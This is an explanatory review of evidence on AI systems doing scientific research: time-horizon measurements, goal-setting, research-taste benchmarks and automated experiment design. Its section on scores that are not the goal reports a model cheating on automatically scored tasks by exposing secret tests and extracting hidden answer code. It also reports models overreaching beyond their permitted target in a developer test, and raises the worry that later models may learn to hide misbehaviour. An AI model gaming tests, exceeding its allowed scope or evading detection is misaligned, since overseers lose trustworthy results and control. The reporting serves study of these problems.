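Between the two Claude models, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by less than half. Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon is about ten times its 80 per cent horizon, which makes b roughly 0.6. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model's 90 per cent horizon would be only about 18 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours might matter to someone who can check the work and throw away failures, but someone who has to rely on every result would care about the 18 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because it would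 need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" in *When AI builds itself* (2026). To estimate a horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. The suite had few tasks long enough for the model to usually fail. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also from METR, notes that the longest tasks in the original set took people about 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already very wide for this reason.

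The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

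The more important limitation is the kind of task. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who did them had no background in the project, so their times resemble a new contractor's rather than an experienced employee's. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Real research projects are messier still, and Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing. The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally point to much shorter horizons than METR's, and that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group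 Epoch AI tested six models on some of its own work and that none met its standard for employees.

METR has tried to close part of this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports measurements on an enlarged suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, a figure it takes second-hand from the news site The Information. Like every time horizon, this figure mixes skill with goal-directedness, since an agent can fail a week-long task because it can't do one of the steps or because it stops too early.

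### When the score is not the goal

Models can also cheat on automatically scored tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the task's secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

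METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50 per cent horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

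A made-up example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose that Sol makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the runs with cheating are excluded. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, raising the success rate at one task length from 40 to 80 per cent lengthens the horizon about twentyfold.

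The measure of goal-directedness has the same weakness, because its result depends on what the researchers count as success. If they count points on a test, a model that steals the answers looks extremely goal-directed and may score above 1, because it does better than it could without cheating. If they count problems solved, which is what people wanted, the same behaviour is a failure, even though the model pursued points effectively.

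This matters for research because scientists often measure a proxy for what they want to know. Suppose a team asks an agent to develop a blood test for a disease and scores the test on stored samples. If most of the samples from people with the disease came from one hospital, the agent could get a high score with a test that recognises that hospital's tubes. The test would seem to work until someone tried it on samples from other hospitals.

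Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers who saw it. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to make it appear that it had succeeded. The collection also includes software that designed quantum optics experiments that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. They argue that the same kind of search produces both, since a system that ignores human habits will find loopholes as well as new ideas. If so, stricter limits on what a system may try could prevent some discoveries, and checking its results independently would be the better protection.

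Developers have made some progress in reducing overreach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives models a difficult or impossible task and checks whether they go beyond the target they are permitted to work on. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of overreach. METR also warns that if later models show less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

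### Working out an unstated goal

Unlike every test so far, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes with no instructions. An agent is put into a game-like environment it has never seen and has to find out what its moves do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own paper, reports that the best score among leading models at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

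Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the two figures come from the same model run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness, a "provider adapter", lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. For example, if Astra presses a switch to find out whether it opens a distant door, it still has that plan when it reaches the door, whereas under the standard harness it has to work out again why it was walking there.

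The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models, but 99.9 per cent is probably a better guide to what Astra could do in a laboratory, since nobody would make a working research agent forget its reasoning after each step. Business Standard adds that with the adapter Astra finished 96 per cent of the levels in fewer moves than a typical person needed. Both scores are far above the earlier 0.50 per cent. As recently as February, Arghal and colleagues had avoided grids with hidden areas because even the best models handled them badly and kept retracing their steps.

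ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, because its environments are closed and follow fixed rules. The games also differ from science in that a designer gave each one a goal, which an agent can expect to find if it explores for long enough. A scientist with a set of odd measurements can't assume there is a goal worth pursuing, because the measurements may point to a new effect or to a loose cable, and finding out which may not be worth the time.

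### Setting a goal of one's own

A language model produces nothing until a person or a program sends it text, so none literally sets a goal unprompted. A more useful question is how much the prompt leaves open. Adam drew up its own list of enzymes to investigate, but people had given it the field, the organism and the model of metabolism that the list came from.

Newer systems have more freedom to choose what to investigate. Scientific American describes one from James Zou's group at Stanford University, which receives a published paper and its data and looks for anything the authors missed. It found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell up as they die, an idea the authors had not explored. Nobody had asked about swelling, so the system found the question as well as the answer, although people had chosen the disease, the paper and the data.

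There is little evidence of anything more open than this. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from August 2026, finds that systems that form goals mostly do so within one domain and lack the intrinsic drives needed for open-ended exploration. OpenAI's automated research intern works on tasks that people define. When Sol cheated by looking for hidden tests, nobody had asked it to, but it did so to achieve a score that its testers had set.

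Models may also handle their goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes an experiment in which participants could drop their current goal for a better one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many goals as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. In research, that much persistence would waste effort whenever the first idea was poor.

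Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in Scientific American that AI systems built with current methods will struggle to come up with fresh, creative questions because they have no experience of the world beyond the data that people feed them. He accepts that AI can speed up science, but considers it hype to claim that machines will make Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists.

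Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, disagrees. In the same article, he calls it inevitable that models will generate their own questions and run their own experiments, and he expects a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 at the latest. His laboratory is trying to build such a system, so he has a stake in the prediction. Zou replies more modestly that his agent is already "beginning to autonomously find new things".

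AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is a better argument for the optimists. Dharna and colleagues quote one of its creators, David Silver, on how it rediscovered opening patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them in favor of its own. Professionals now study the new ones. Evidently a machine can have original ideas without having lived a human life. But the rules of Go had already settled what counted as winning, so the program found new ways to reach a goal that people had set. The example doesn't address Kambhampati's doubt, which is about finding new goals.

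His argument is probably stronger for subjects like nursing or childhood, where asking a good question may well depend on having lived among people, than for number theory, where it mostly depends on knowing the subject. He was speaking in October 2025, before the jump on ARC-AGI-3, but success at a game with a built-in goal is only weak evidence against him.

In one test in METR's November 2026 update, researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which set the topic but let the models choose what to measure. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

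## How well AI systems choose which questions and experiments are worth doing

Laboratories have to prioritise because they always have more possible projects than they have time, money and equipment to pursue. AI systems have become good at parts of this job, and the best can now use a fixed experimental budget more efficiently than human experts, at least on a small set of AI research tasks. There is much less evidence that they can tell which problems are worth studying.

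Suppose a hospital laboratory can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. One has an 80 per cent chance of making a blood test slightly more accurate. The other has a 10 per cent chance of finding the cause of a disease. If finding the cause is worth five times as much as improving the test, the blood test is the better bet, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 5. If it is worth twenty times as much, the search for the cause is better. The laboratory therefore has to judge what each project costs, how likely it is to work, and how much the result would matter.

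Research taste is skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth doing before the results are known. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define it more broadly in *TasteVal*, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, although their test leaves out picking problems. Some forecasting models of AI progress include taste as a parameter, which is another reason to measure it.

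How well an AI system chooses research questions is nearly impossible to measure directly, because it can take decades to find out whether a choice was good. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists did not grasp their importance until 1900, so a judge in 1880 would probably have rated his choice of research poorly. Nobody sees the results of rejected projects either. If a hospital laboratory chooses to improve its blood test for a disease instead of looking for the cause, it never learns whether it would have found the cause. How much a result matters also depends partly on values. A patient who needs a diagnosis this year and a biologist who wants to understand the disease may rank the two projects differently without either being wrong.

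Researchers have therefore tested AI systems on proxies, easier tasks that someone with good taste ought to do well. But a system might also do well on a proxy just by knowing the literature.

### Predicting which idea will work

BrainBench, a 2024 test, paired genuine abstracts from neuroscience papers with versions whose results had been altered. Language models picked the genuine abstract about 81 per cent of the time and neuroscientists about 63 per cent. The test covered predicting results rather than choosing experiments, because researchers had already decided that all of these studies were worth doing.

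Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something closer to a real decision. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and had a model predict which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that searched for related papers. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one method newer than GPT-4.1's original training data. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time.

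They also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 researchers, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the system on 29 (64.4 per cent), a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27, but choosing those researchers after seeing their scores inflates the result. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement, presumably less than someone would spend deciding what to work on for the next year.

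*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, a task known in the paper as comparative empirical forecasting. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained a small open model to pick the winner. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the winner in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time would score 25 per cent. The trained model scored 77.1 per cent on 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training, but no human researchers took the test.

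The small model's advantage disappeared outside language processing, the field it had trained on. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0. The main test used new ideas, but they came from the same leaderboards and years as the training data. The model could have learned which families of methods tend to score best on those leaderboards, which would help less with a new kind of problem.

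Some of what it learned seems to carry over. A version trained to reason before answering scored 49.1 per cent on the other fields and 67.5 per cent on the test pairs that Wen and colleagues built. Yet this version often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods usually beat older ones, so a model can often choose correctly by favouring the newer method, without understanding either. Wen and colleagues checked their own system for the same habit and found little sign of it.

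A predictor like this could still save a laboratory a lot of money. If the laboratory can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs, it will pick the better idea about 50 times by tossing a coin and about 77 times by using a predictor that is right 77 per cent of the time. Someone still has to decide whether a higher score on that benchmark is worth having.

### Predicting what a field will do next

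Choosing a project also involves guessing what is about to become possible. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier AI on this with CUSP, a collection of questions about 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. The events include findings published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, prominent AI papers and new benchmark records.

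One example is a December 2025 finding about opioids. A drug that acts on the morphine receptor in an unusual way strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the finding in several forms. It answered that no one would show this by December 2025, but that someone would show that such a drug did *not* strengthen pain relief. It also picked the wrong approach from a list of four and guessed that the discovery would come in November 2029.

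GPT-5.4 chose the right approach on 79.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When it had to propose an approach itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what had worked. On the yes-or-no questions, none of the six models in the study scored above 53 per cent, and answering no every time would have scored 57. All six tended to predict that advances would come later than they did.

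The poor yes-or-no result may be partly due to how the questions were made. A very specific finding is unlikely to appear by a given date, so a careful forecaster who didn't know the questions were based on published findings would answer no to most of them. GPT-5.4 gave roughly that reason for its wrong answer about opioids, although it leaned towards yes over the whole set. More importantly, it was right only about 50 per cent of the time even on events from before its training data ended. If a model can't tell true claims from altered ones about papers it may have read, poor foresight isn't the only reason it fails on later papers.

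Wu and colleagues tested human participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 events related to AI, giving both the same evidence from before each event. The people answered 73.0 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions, the people scored 67.0 per cent and GPT-4o scored 40.0 per cent.

GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so this is a poor guide to how people compare with current AI. GPT-5.4 scored 79.2 per cent on multiple choice, which is higher than the human score, but it answered a different and larger set of questions. On yes-or-no questions GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o, so the human lead there might survive a comparison with a newer model. But memory might explain part of that lead. The participants answered after many of the events had happened, and some may have half-remembered the answers despite instructions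 to skip anything they recognised.

Another problem is that vague predictions are easier to match. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on whether their ideas matched papers that a research community published later. The small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts. A prediction that someone will improve how models handle long documents, for example, is almost bound to match something. Li and colleagues could not establish how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from breadth.

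A system could get a perfect score on these tests just by predicting where a field is heading. But a scientist with taste sometimes works on problems that others are ignoring, as Mendel did.

### Agreeing with experts about what matters

The importance of a question can't be checked against a right answer the way a prediction can, so some researchers compare a model's preferences with those of experienced scientists. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models propose the biggest breakthroughs of 2025 and the most important questions for 2026 in five fields. People and AI agents then voted on the proposals. In the last round, ten professors and 30 agents acting as professors chose from a shortlist of 30.

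Zhao and colleagues compared professors' and agents' votes on artificial intelligence, using a measure that is 0 when two groups spread their votes identically and rises as they differ. It was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. A proposed question about how to build evaluation standards that capture AI's real-world reliability got seven votes from the professors and none from the agents.

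The paper concludes that agents agree with experts about past breakthroughs but differ from them about future questions. That conclusion depends heavily on the ten professors. In an earlier round, with 30 graduate students and 70 agents, the distances between the two groups were 0.394 for breakthroughs and 0.370 for questions, so the agents differed from the students slightly more about the past. All the agents also ran on GPT-5, with different invented backgrounds, so their votes are closer to one opinion repeated many times than to independent opinions. Agreement about past breakthroughs is also weak evidence of taste, because a model can learn from the literature which results people have praised.

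*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) covers only proposals for future work. Experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs, selected using judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. People agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. These pairs are probably easier than most of the choices a research manager faces, because people were confident about them.

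Models that disagree with experts are not always wrong. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that eight models repeatedly, and often consistently, preferred research directions other than those a paper's authors recommended. Authors may recommend whatever their laboratory is equipped to do next. Nobody can tell whether the authors or the models chose better without pursuing both directions.

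A model that lacks information can also appear to have bad taste in research. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) evaluates ten models' judgements of 300 papers from six disciplines. Giving the models a structured set of tools raised the scores of four of them from roughly 20–33 to 47–52, or from grade E to grade D on the benchmark's scale.

### Training models on scientific judgement

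Developers can try to train taste into models that lack it, but it is difficult to find enough examples of good judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to provide them. The training data are pairs of papers, each reduced to a title and abstract, labelled by which had more citations in relative terms. A model called Scientific Judge learns to predict the label. The developers then reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing ideas that Scientific Judge rates highly.

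Citations record the decisions of many scientists over several years, which no expert panel can match, but they also reflect fashion. Mendel's paper was rarely cited for more than thirty years, so a system trained on citations during that time would have learned that it was not worth imitating. Rewarding a model for predicted citations makes this worse, because the easiest way to earn the reward may be to propose a small variation on whatever is popular. Agents that exploit a test's scoring rule present the same problem, although nobody would consider proposing a popular variation to be cheating.

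Following fashion does less to improve benchmark results. Both Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues suggest using their predictors as rewards for models that generate ideas. Wen and colleagues' predictor was right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished projects, including some that an AI system had proposed, but the test included only 35 ideas. Relying on benchmark results also limits the method to questions that have a benchmark.

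### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Research ideas that look good on paper can do worse once they are carried out, as Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found in two studies of research on language processing. In 2024, more than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and the reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In 2025, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study, each spending more than 100 hours on the work. When reviewers scored the finished projects, ratings had fallen further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that the model's original advantage disappeared.

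The model in those studies is now old, but the result is still a reason for caution about every test that scores ideas before anyone has tried them. An idea can seem novel because nobody has thought of it, or because experts have thought of it and can see why it won't work, and a reviewer can't always tell which from a one-page proposal.

Kanke has since run a similar test on much newer models. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Researchers usually don't learn how rejected experiments would have turned out, so Kanke had separate agents attempt all 415 proposals. Three models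 then judged the results.

They judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Most of the experiments either extended the paper or checked one of its claims, and about 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. One laboratory might not mind this, but if a hundred laboratories relied on these models, many of them could end up running the same experiment.

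The rankings test taste more directly. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first did about as well, so the result may not reflect skill at ranking. The first one written was also the model's top choice in 47 per cent of cases, and it tended to be an obvious experiment. Either the models produce their best idea first, or both they and the judges rate obvious experiments highly.

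The judges were models too, and two of the three were also being tested. Kanke did not have human researchers do the same task, so the results don't show whether people would rank their own ideas any better.

### Spending a fixed budget

Kanke's rankings had no consequences, because every experiment went ahead anyway. In TasteVal, each experiment uses up part of a budget of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems with clear numerical scores. An example they published, but did not use in the benchmark, is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages. The model under test decides on an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next.

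They also recruited 24 human experts, who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the problems with the same coding agent and budget. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the comparison uses only the best human attempt.

The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A typical run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary. This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can beat specialists at choosing experiments, especially since the model's average run was compared with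 the best human run.

Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result but only gradually better at improving on it. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have been doubling about every 15 months.

Knowledge of the literature may explain much of this success. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions by originality, and it found none with a major component new to the literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined known methods in new ways. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 per cent of their solutions were also new combinations of known methods. On problems like these, taste may mostly be choosing well among known methods, for people as well as machines.

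The clear scores also make the problems easier than much real research, where scientists often have to work out for themselves what would count as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

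In the hospital example, TasteVal would begin after the laboratory had decided to improve the blood test. To test that earlier decision, Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same budget each to divide among their own ideas. AI companies don't seem to have handed this decision to their own agents. According to Kanke, METR looked at how four leading companies were using agents in early 2026 and saw no sign that agents were deciding what to research or how to spend the money.

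## How well AI systems design experiments

AI systems can already design some experiments better than people, mainly when someone has listed the available ingredients or components and said what counts as a good result. They are less reliable at ruling out other explanations of a result, and people still decide which kinds of explanation to consider.

A good experiment can distinguish between the plausible hypotheses with a reasonable use of resources. Suppose a gardener's tomato plants turn yellow, and she suspects either a lack of nitrogen or too much water. If she fertilises every plant and also waters them less, they may recover, but she won't know why. If she fertilises half of them and changes nothing else, the fertilised plants should recover better than the rest only if they lacked nitrogen, and the test uses just one bag of fertiliser.

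### Measuring what an experiment can reveal

Expected information gain puts a number on this. It is the average amount by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits. The uncertainty at any moment is

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of a hypothesis and Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. For an experiment,

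expected information gain = present uncertainty − average uncertainty left after the result

The average counts each possible result in proportion to its probability.

Suppose that exactly one of eight yeast genes encodes an enzyme, that all eight are equally likely, and that tests are never wrong. The uncertainty is then 3 bits. If a laboratory tests one gene, it has a 1 in 8 chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a 7 in 8 chance of a no, which leaves seven genes, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the test provides about 0.54 bits of information. If the laboratory instead tests four genes together, yes and no are equally likely, and either answer leaves four genes, or 2 bits. This test provides 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no test can give.

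But if the single test costs 10 and the pooled test costs 25, the single test gains 0.054 bits per unit of cost and the pooled test gains 0.040. The pooled test is better value only if it costs less than about 18.

Testing one gene at a time also costs less over the whole search, at about 44 for an average of 4.4 tests. Halving the list each time takes a pool of four, a pool of two and a single test, which together cost 60 if each pool costs 25. However, if each test takes four days, as Adam's did, halving finishes in 12 days, while testing one by one takes between 17 and 18 on average, so a laboratory in a hurry might prefer halving despite the higher cost.

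A test's error rate matters as much as the choice of test. If the pooled test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, slightly less than a perfect test of a single gene.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it takes the list of hypotheses as given. Adam searched for the gene encoding 2-aminoadipate transaminase, and three genes turned out to encode it. A program that assumed there was exactly one would have stopped after finding the first and missed the other two.

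### How Adam chose its experiments

King explains that Adam chose experiments to discriminate among competing hypotheses and revised the hypotheses' probabilities after each result. The chemicals it could add to the yeast's food varied enormously in price. For each possible experiment, the software added its price to an estimate of what the rest of the search would cost, then picked the experiment with the lowest total. Calculating the remaining cost exactly would have meant considering every possible sequence of experiments, so the software estimated it by multiplying the average price of an experiment by the uncertainty likely to remain.

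In the eight-gene example, suppose later tests cost 17.5 on average. The total cost is then 10 + 17.5 × 2.46, or about 53, for the single test and 25 + 17.5 × 2, or 60, for the pooled test, so this rule also selects the single test.

In a 2004 *Nature* paper, King's group tested the method on a part of yeast metabolism that biologists already understood. It cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and it was competitive with human volunteers. So a machine could already choose experiments about as well as people when the problem was small and the hypotheses were written down in advance.

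BoxingGym, a benchmark that Kanishk Gandhi, Michael Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well language models design experiments in ten simulated environments based on fields such as psychology and ecology. In one, the model has to learn how strongly a person prefers money now to money later by offering them choices. Asking whether the person wants $1 today or $100 tomorrow would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone would take the $100. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they can estimate how much information each possible question would yield and compare the model's choices with better ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled both to choose experiments and to explain what it had found, and adding an explicit statistical model did not reliably help.

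SciGym, another 2025 benchmark, lets models run experiments on simulated biological systems. The six leading models in its first evaluation all did much worse as the systems became more complex.

Deepro Choudhury and colleagues had more success with BED-LLM, a 2025 method in which a language model suggests hypotheses and questions, and a separate calculation picks the question with the highest expected information gain. In games of twenty questions, this did considerably better than letting the model pick questions directly. Adam worked similarly, but its hypotheses came from a logical model of yeast instead of a language model.

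These results are old for this field. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a newer model can probe an unfamiliar environment efficiently, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at spending an experimental budget in TasteVal. The 2025 failures are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do in a small simulated world. They are better evidence of why a laboratory might still want an ordinary program to do the arithmetic.

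### Looking for the best result

Many laboratories, like Eve's, are used only to find the best result, such as the strongest alloy or the highest yield. King lists Bayesian optimisation as a method that self-driving laboratories commonly use for this. It uses the results so far to predict the outcome of every untested recipe, estimates a margin of error for each prediction, and chooses what to try next based on the predictions and their margins of error.

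Suppose the best yield so far is 52 grams. The model predicts 50 grams for recipe A, with a typical error of 2 grams, and 45 grams for recipe B, with a typical error of 15 grams. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 16 per cent chance of beating 52 grams and B has about a 32 per cent chance. The program would therefore usually try B, even though its predicted yield is lower.

A program like this has little reason to run a test with a poor predicted result, even if the test would explain a lot. For example, a scientist who wants to know why a recipe works has to try leaving out an ingredient to see whether it does anything, though this will often spoil the product.

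Machines can be far ahead of people when the goal is to find a better design rather than explain it. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program called Melvin, first published in 2016, that arranges mirrors, beam splitters and other parts on a simulated optical table, calculates how they would affect light, and saves useful arrangements to use in later designs. Melvin found ways to produce complicated quantum states that Krenn and his colleagues had not been able to work out how to make.

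In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a related approach to design detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. In simulations, the best designs clearly outperformed the best human designs and could increase the volume of space we can observe by up to 50 times. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a 50-fold increase would mean detecting events about 3.7 times as far away. Nobody has built one of these detectors, so the claim depends on how well the simulations capture the practical difficulties.

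Computers outperform people at designing these optical experiments partly because there are so many possible arrangements. If a set-up has 15 places and any of 10 parts can go in each, there are 10¹⁵ arrangements, and a physicist who checked one every second would need about 30 million years. Physicists also understand light well enough that a computer can check each arrangement with little computation. But Krenn and his colleagues chose the goal, the parts and the rules of the simulation.

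Tests are rarely this cheap in biology, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that each biomedical test is also only partly informative. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, find that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance.

### Thirty thousand recipes for a protein

A robotic laboratory can make up for some of this by running a huge number of small experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and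 GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield was 27 per cent higher. GPT-5 had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made the $698 recipe possible before it had access to the paper containing that recipe.

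The prices don't give a clear comparison between GPT-5 and people, because the two had different goals. The team behind the $698 recipe aimed to reduce the cost of the chemicals, while GPT-5's goal was to reduce the total cost, most of which now comes from the extract and the DNA. GPT-5's recipe also had a lower chemical cost, at $26 a gram compared with $60, but GPT-5 had the team's paper to learn from.

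The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. By then people had switched to a different DNA template, improved the cell extract, and given GPT-5 a computer with internet access, the rival paper, and more detailed data about each run. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The study shows that GPT-5 can run a successful search, but it did not compare GPT-5 with human designers or a conventional optimisation program using the same robots, so it does not show that GPT-5 searches better than they do.

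Smith and colleagues also had another language model act as a senior scientist and score the designs in advance. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and the team could not establish that the scoring helped. When they used one of the top recipes to make twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method, so a recipe that is excellent for one protein may need reworking for another.

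### A better way to copy DNA

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study with the start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 had far fewer experiments to work with. GPT-5 proposed ways to improve molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to take them up and copy them. Scientists carried out the proposed changes and sent back the results. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

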